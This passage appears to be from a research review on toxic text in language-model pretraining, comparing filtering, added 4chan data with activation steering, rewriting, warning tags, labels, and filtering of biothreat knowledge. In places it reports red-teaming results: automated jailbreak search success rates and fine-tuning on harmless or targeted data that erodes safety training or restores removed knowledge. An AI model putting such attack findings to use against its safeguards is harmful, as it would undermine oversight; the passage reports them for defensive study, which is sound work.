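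Comparable figures for the largest commercial models are hard to find. According to Kini and colleagues, the developers' reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 cover safety and bias but not toxicity.

The gap is wider for other languages, since all of these measurements used English prompts. Dan and colleagues report that methods that work in English routinely do worse in languages with little training text or complex word forms. They want standard tests shaped by native cultures from the start, instead of translated English prompts, and warn that progress outside English is easy to overstate without such tests.

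## Whether toxic text should stay in the training data

Self-debiasing, activation steering and requests for self-correction all draw on what a model has learned about toxic language. If that knowledge comes from toxic text in pretraining, removing the text may also remove what the model needs to avoid toxic output. Welbl and colleagues had already suspected this when strict filtering made toxicity harder to detect from their models' internal representations.

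### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on C4 web pages, after removing pages that Perspective scored above some toxicity threshold. One "inverse" filter removed the least toxic pages instead. To test recognition, they fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text and averaged its results on four test sets. The table gives average changes relative to the unfiltered model.

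| Pages removed | Text kept | Recognition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Removing pages with a toxicity score above 0.5 cut toxic output by a third and reduced the models' ability to recognise toxic text by less than 2%. Most of the loss under the strictest filter came from DynaHate, a collection designed to be hard for classifiers, where the score on the last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, the score fell from 91.1 to 90.2. However, every model had been trained on labelled examples before the test, which may have restored some of the ability that filtering removed, so a model that relies on pretraining alone could lose more.

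The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, so some of the damage may come from the smaller amount of training text. That can't explain all of the damage, because the inverse filter also removed text and recognition improved. It better explains the 2.7% drop in question answering under the strictest filter. In small models, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that removing all toxic sentences (3.39% of the text) slightly harmed general performance, and that removing as many harmless sentences did the same harm. Only removing the toxic sentences made the models much less biased.

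Toxic text can be well written. In the Pile, a large collection of training text, books were the most toxic source and among the best written. Leaving books out of the training data cut toxic output by 6.2% but also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%.

### A toy model of overlapping directions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that adding toxic text to pretraining can make the finished model less toxic. Their argument starts from the fact that a model has more properties to represent than it has numbers in an embedding, so some of the directions that represent those properties must overlap. Li and colleagues suspected that the overlap is worst for properties that are rare in the training text.

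They measured the overlap of property i by its largest cosine with any other property, ignoring the sign:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1. For N directions in M dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

or more.

The researchers trained tiny transformers with four-dimensional embeddings on sequences of four symbols. Each sequence followed one of three rules, and each rule repeated the symbols in a different order. Each rule allowed four sequences, so the model had to fit 12 properties into four dimensions. The formula gives a minimum overlap of 0.43 for this case, and the typical overlap was about 0.8. When few of the training sequences came from one rule, that rule's directions overlapped with others more than usual. The overlap fell towards the typical value as the researchers added examples of the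 rule.

By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction it shares with harmless things, so that steering away from toxicity damages them too. The analogy is loose, because an embedding of only four numbers has very little room for separate directions. Toxic text also shares most of its words and grammar with other text, so even a heavily filtered model learns a lot about the language used in insults.

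### Adding 4chan posts

The researchers then trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, varied the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 points, and trained two models on each mixture. General knowledge hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, was 31.2% without 4chan posts and 32.1% with 10%.

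The models classified ToxiGen sentences more accurately as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose. Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe for toxicity on every attention head. Average probe accuracy was higher in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). This gain was small, but the number of heads with very accurate probes grew more noticeably, and these are the heads that matter for steering.

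For the main test, they steered 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. They also tried DPO and a prompt asking the model to be respectful. The table shows toxicity scores from Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. Prediction loss is the average −log p per token on ordinary web text, so a higher number means more damage to the model.

| Model and treatment | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Prediction loss |
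|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 31.15 | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| Clean, request | 31.00 | 32.12 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 24.83 | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 20.41 | 28.31 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 13.33 | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| Clean, DPO | 29.67 | 38.86 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 46.08 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, request | 24.84 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 20.09 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
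| 10% toxic, medium steering | 14.28 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 7.11 | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| 10% toxic, DPO | 13.02 | 27.45 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the model trained with toxic data was much more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering lowered its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.08 to 20.09, below the clean model's 24.83 with the same steering. Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% toxic data and rose again at higher percentages.

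### The same comparison at equal cost

Comparing the models at the same steering strength makes training on toxic data look better than it is, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the model trained on that data. The strongest setting raised that model's loss to 3.23, so the typical probability it gave the correct token fell from 7.3% to 4.0%. It is fairer to compare the models at equal loss.

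The toxic-data model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). Their toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts were 14.28 and 13.33, so the toxic data gave no advantage there. On ToxiGen it gave a large advantage, with scores of 8.19 and 19.82. With gentler steering, the toxic data helped on both tests. At a loss of 2.65, the toxic-data model scored 20.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with about 24 for the clean model, estimated by linear interpolation between its results with weak and medium steering.

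Steering has a clear benefit on ToxiGen's hateful text without slurs and a modest one on RealToxicityPrompts. The ToxiGen result needs some caution, though, because the researchers had trained their head probes on ToxiGen sentences. If they steered with the same probes, the method had an advantage on that test.

The results from the written request and DPO support the claim better. The request hardly lowered the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts but nearly halved the toxic-data model's score, at the same loss of 2.62. After DPO, the scores were 13.02 with toxic data and 29.67 without, again at almost the same loss. The size of that gap may depend on the training examples. Li and colleagues used general preferences between chatbot answers, which hardly reduced the clean model's toxicity. In the earlier experiments with GPT-2, DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations more than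 halved toxicity without any added 4chan posts. Nobody has tried such pairs on Li and colleagues' models.

Their test of resistance to attack provides weaker evidence. With strong steering, an automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards succeeded on 38.5% of harmful requests for the model trained with toxic data and 46% for the model trained on clean data. With 200 requests, this gap could well be due to chance, and steering had also degraded the toxic-data model more.

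The result comes from one model size, a small amount of training text and a single toxic source with its own style. The best share of toxic data, 10%, may differ for a larger model or a different forum, and there seems to be no published replication at a larger scale. A practical risk is that anyone with access to the parameters can leave the steering out, and the model without steering scores 46, compared with 31 for the clean model. The approach therefore suits a company that keeps its model behind its own interface better than one that publishes the weights.

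### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in plain filtering but drew a different conclusion. In *Safety Pretraining*, they had language models score web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 so that it explained the harm. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst text, with scores of 4 and 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into short moral lessons.

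All the models later received ordinary safety training and then almost never complied with harmful requests. Differences between them appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
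| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added | about 8% |

Deleting all the harmful text made the model slightly less safe than keeping it all, which agrees with Li and colleagues' findings. Rewriting the harmful text worked better than leaving it raw, and each further step helped. However, these figures measure compliance with dangerous requests, and a model that refuses such requests can still be rude.

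The warning tag is a special token that the researchers inserted at 5% of positions in harmful passages. The model learns to predict the tag wherever the text is harmful, so the tag's probability can be used to detect harmful text. While the model writes, a search method called SafeBeam compares several candidate texts and drops the half in which the tag is most likely to come next. Adding the tags only in fine-tuning worked much worse, with about 30% of requests succeeding after the maths training.

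Several of the same researchers repeated the comparison in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), with models of the same size and 600 billion tokens of text. They introduced the rewriting, refusals and tags at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary sampling, the models that saw only safe text throughout were the least safe straight after pretraining. They had also missed all the refusals and moral lessons, so the lack of harmful text may not be what made them less safe.

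Starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest results with ordinary sampling, while starting immediately worked best with SafeBeam. Starting immediately, with tags, also made harmful text easiest for a linear probe to identify. The models that best separated harmful from safe text internally therefore did not behave best by default. They needed a decoding method that used the separation, which is a problem for the simple view that better recognition leads to better behaviour.

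### Labels as a middle course

Developers can keep toxic text in the training data and label it as toxic. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tried this with models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They used Perspective to score 2,000-token passages for toxicity, and put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of those that scored 0.5 or more. Passages that scored below 0.1 usually got a non-toxic label, and the rest got none. A second version used a number instead of a sentence, such as "toxicity: 0.1". To generate text, the user puts the non-toxic label before the prompt.

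On RealToxicityPrompts, the sentence labels reduced toxicity probability by 61%, to 0.14, while filtering out the toxic passages reduced it by 17%. The labelled models also got slightly better at detecting offensive text (by 1.3%) and did as well as the unlabelled ones on five general tests. But most of the reduction in toxicity depended on adding the label when generating text. Filtering also did little harm here, because only 4% of the passages were toxic and the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, so the filtered model was trained on just as much text.

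Li and colleagues tested the same labels in their own set-up. The sentence labels reduced toxicity to 18.99 on ToxiGen but only to 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, barely below the untreated clean model. When they labelled only C4, the model had few toxic examples from which to learn what the label meant.

A label helps because it settles a question that the model otherwise has to answer from the context. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the probability of the next token x after a context c as a sum over possible kinds of text f:

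p(x | c) = Σ p(x | c, f) × p(f | c)

Suppose a page of abuse leads a model to assign a 90% probability to the text being from a hateful forum and 10% to it being from a news report. If the next word is an insult 20% of the time in the forum and 0.1% of the time in the report, the probability of an insult is about 18%. If a label establishes that the text is from a news report, the probability drops to 0.1%, whatever the page contains.

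A label written into the text is part of the context, so enough abusive text after it can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues therefore gave their 3-billion-parameter model a separate channel for labels, which the text cannot change. The labels come from 844 groups of features found by a sparse autoencoder, and they describe the next few hundred tokens. Labels steered this model more strongly than prompts or activation steering did comparable models, and the model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated those methods. The method is meant for controlling output in general, and reducing toxicity is one possible use.

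### Evidence for removing or penalising toxic text

Other recent results favour removing what models learn from toxic text. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, estimated which training examples most increased the likelihood of toxic continuations. Simply removing these examples, up to 10% of the data, and retraining a small model cut toxicity by only 10% at most. Removing half the data cut it by a third but made perplexity 21% worse.

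They then kept the text and reversed the lesson. For up to 2% of tokens, those most closely tied to toxic output and their neighbours, they flipped the sign of the training penalty:

penalty = −Σ log p (ordinary tokens) + Σ log p (toxic tokens)

Training can now lower the probability of each toxic token while the model still learns from the rest of the page. This made models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did. Coalson and colleagues report that these models have no toxic direction in their layers, which counts against the idea that a model must represent toxicity to avoid it. Still, the method needs toxic text in the training data as examples of what not to write. The experiments used only a billion tokens and models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Detoxify, the classifier that scored the results, had also helped choose the toxic examples, so some of the gain may be specific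 to it.

Rewriting can lower toxicity scores as well. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model rewrite a collection of hate speech while a second model, trained on the hate speech itself, identified the words to suppress. From several rewrites, they kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similar meaning. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on the result cut its toxicity probability on ToxiGen from 0.42 to 0.18. GPT2-XL had already learned from toxic web text in pretraining, so this shows that rewritten text works well as corrective training, but not what happens to a model that never sees the originals. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, rewriting text before pretraining reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences carried over biases from the model that wrote them.

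### Dangerous facts are a different case

Filtering has had its best results in keeping knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to restore that knowledge. This was more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

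When the same researchers examined Maini and colleagues' filtered models, they found no consistent advantage over unfiltered ones in resisting harmful fine-tuning. They suggest the difference lies in what the filter removes. A laboratory method is precise and appears in few documents, and a model needs many exposures to store a fact, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Being abusive or helping a criminal takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from many kinds of text. This hypothesis fits the results so far, but no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of filtering in the same models.

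Developers still filter toxic text out of training data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers removed sexual and other unsafe content before pretraining and added separate safety training afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters. Its examples are filters for child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons, and no developer benefits from keeping either in the data.
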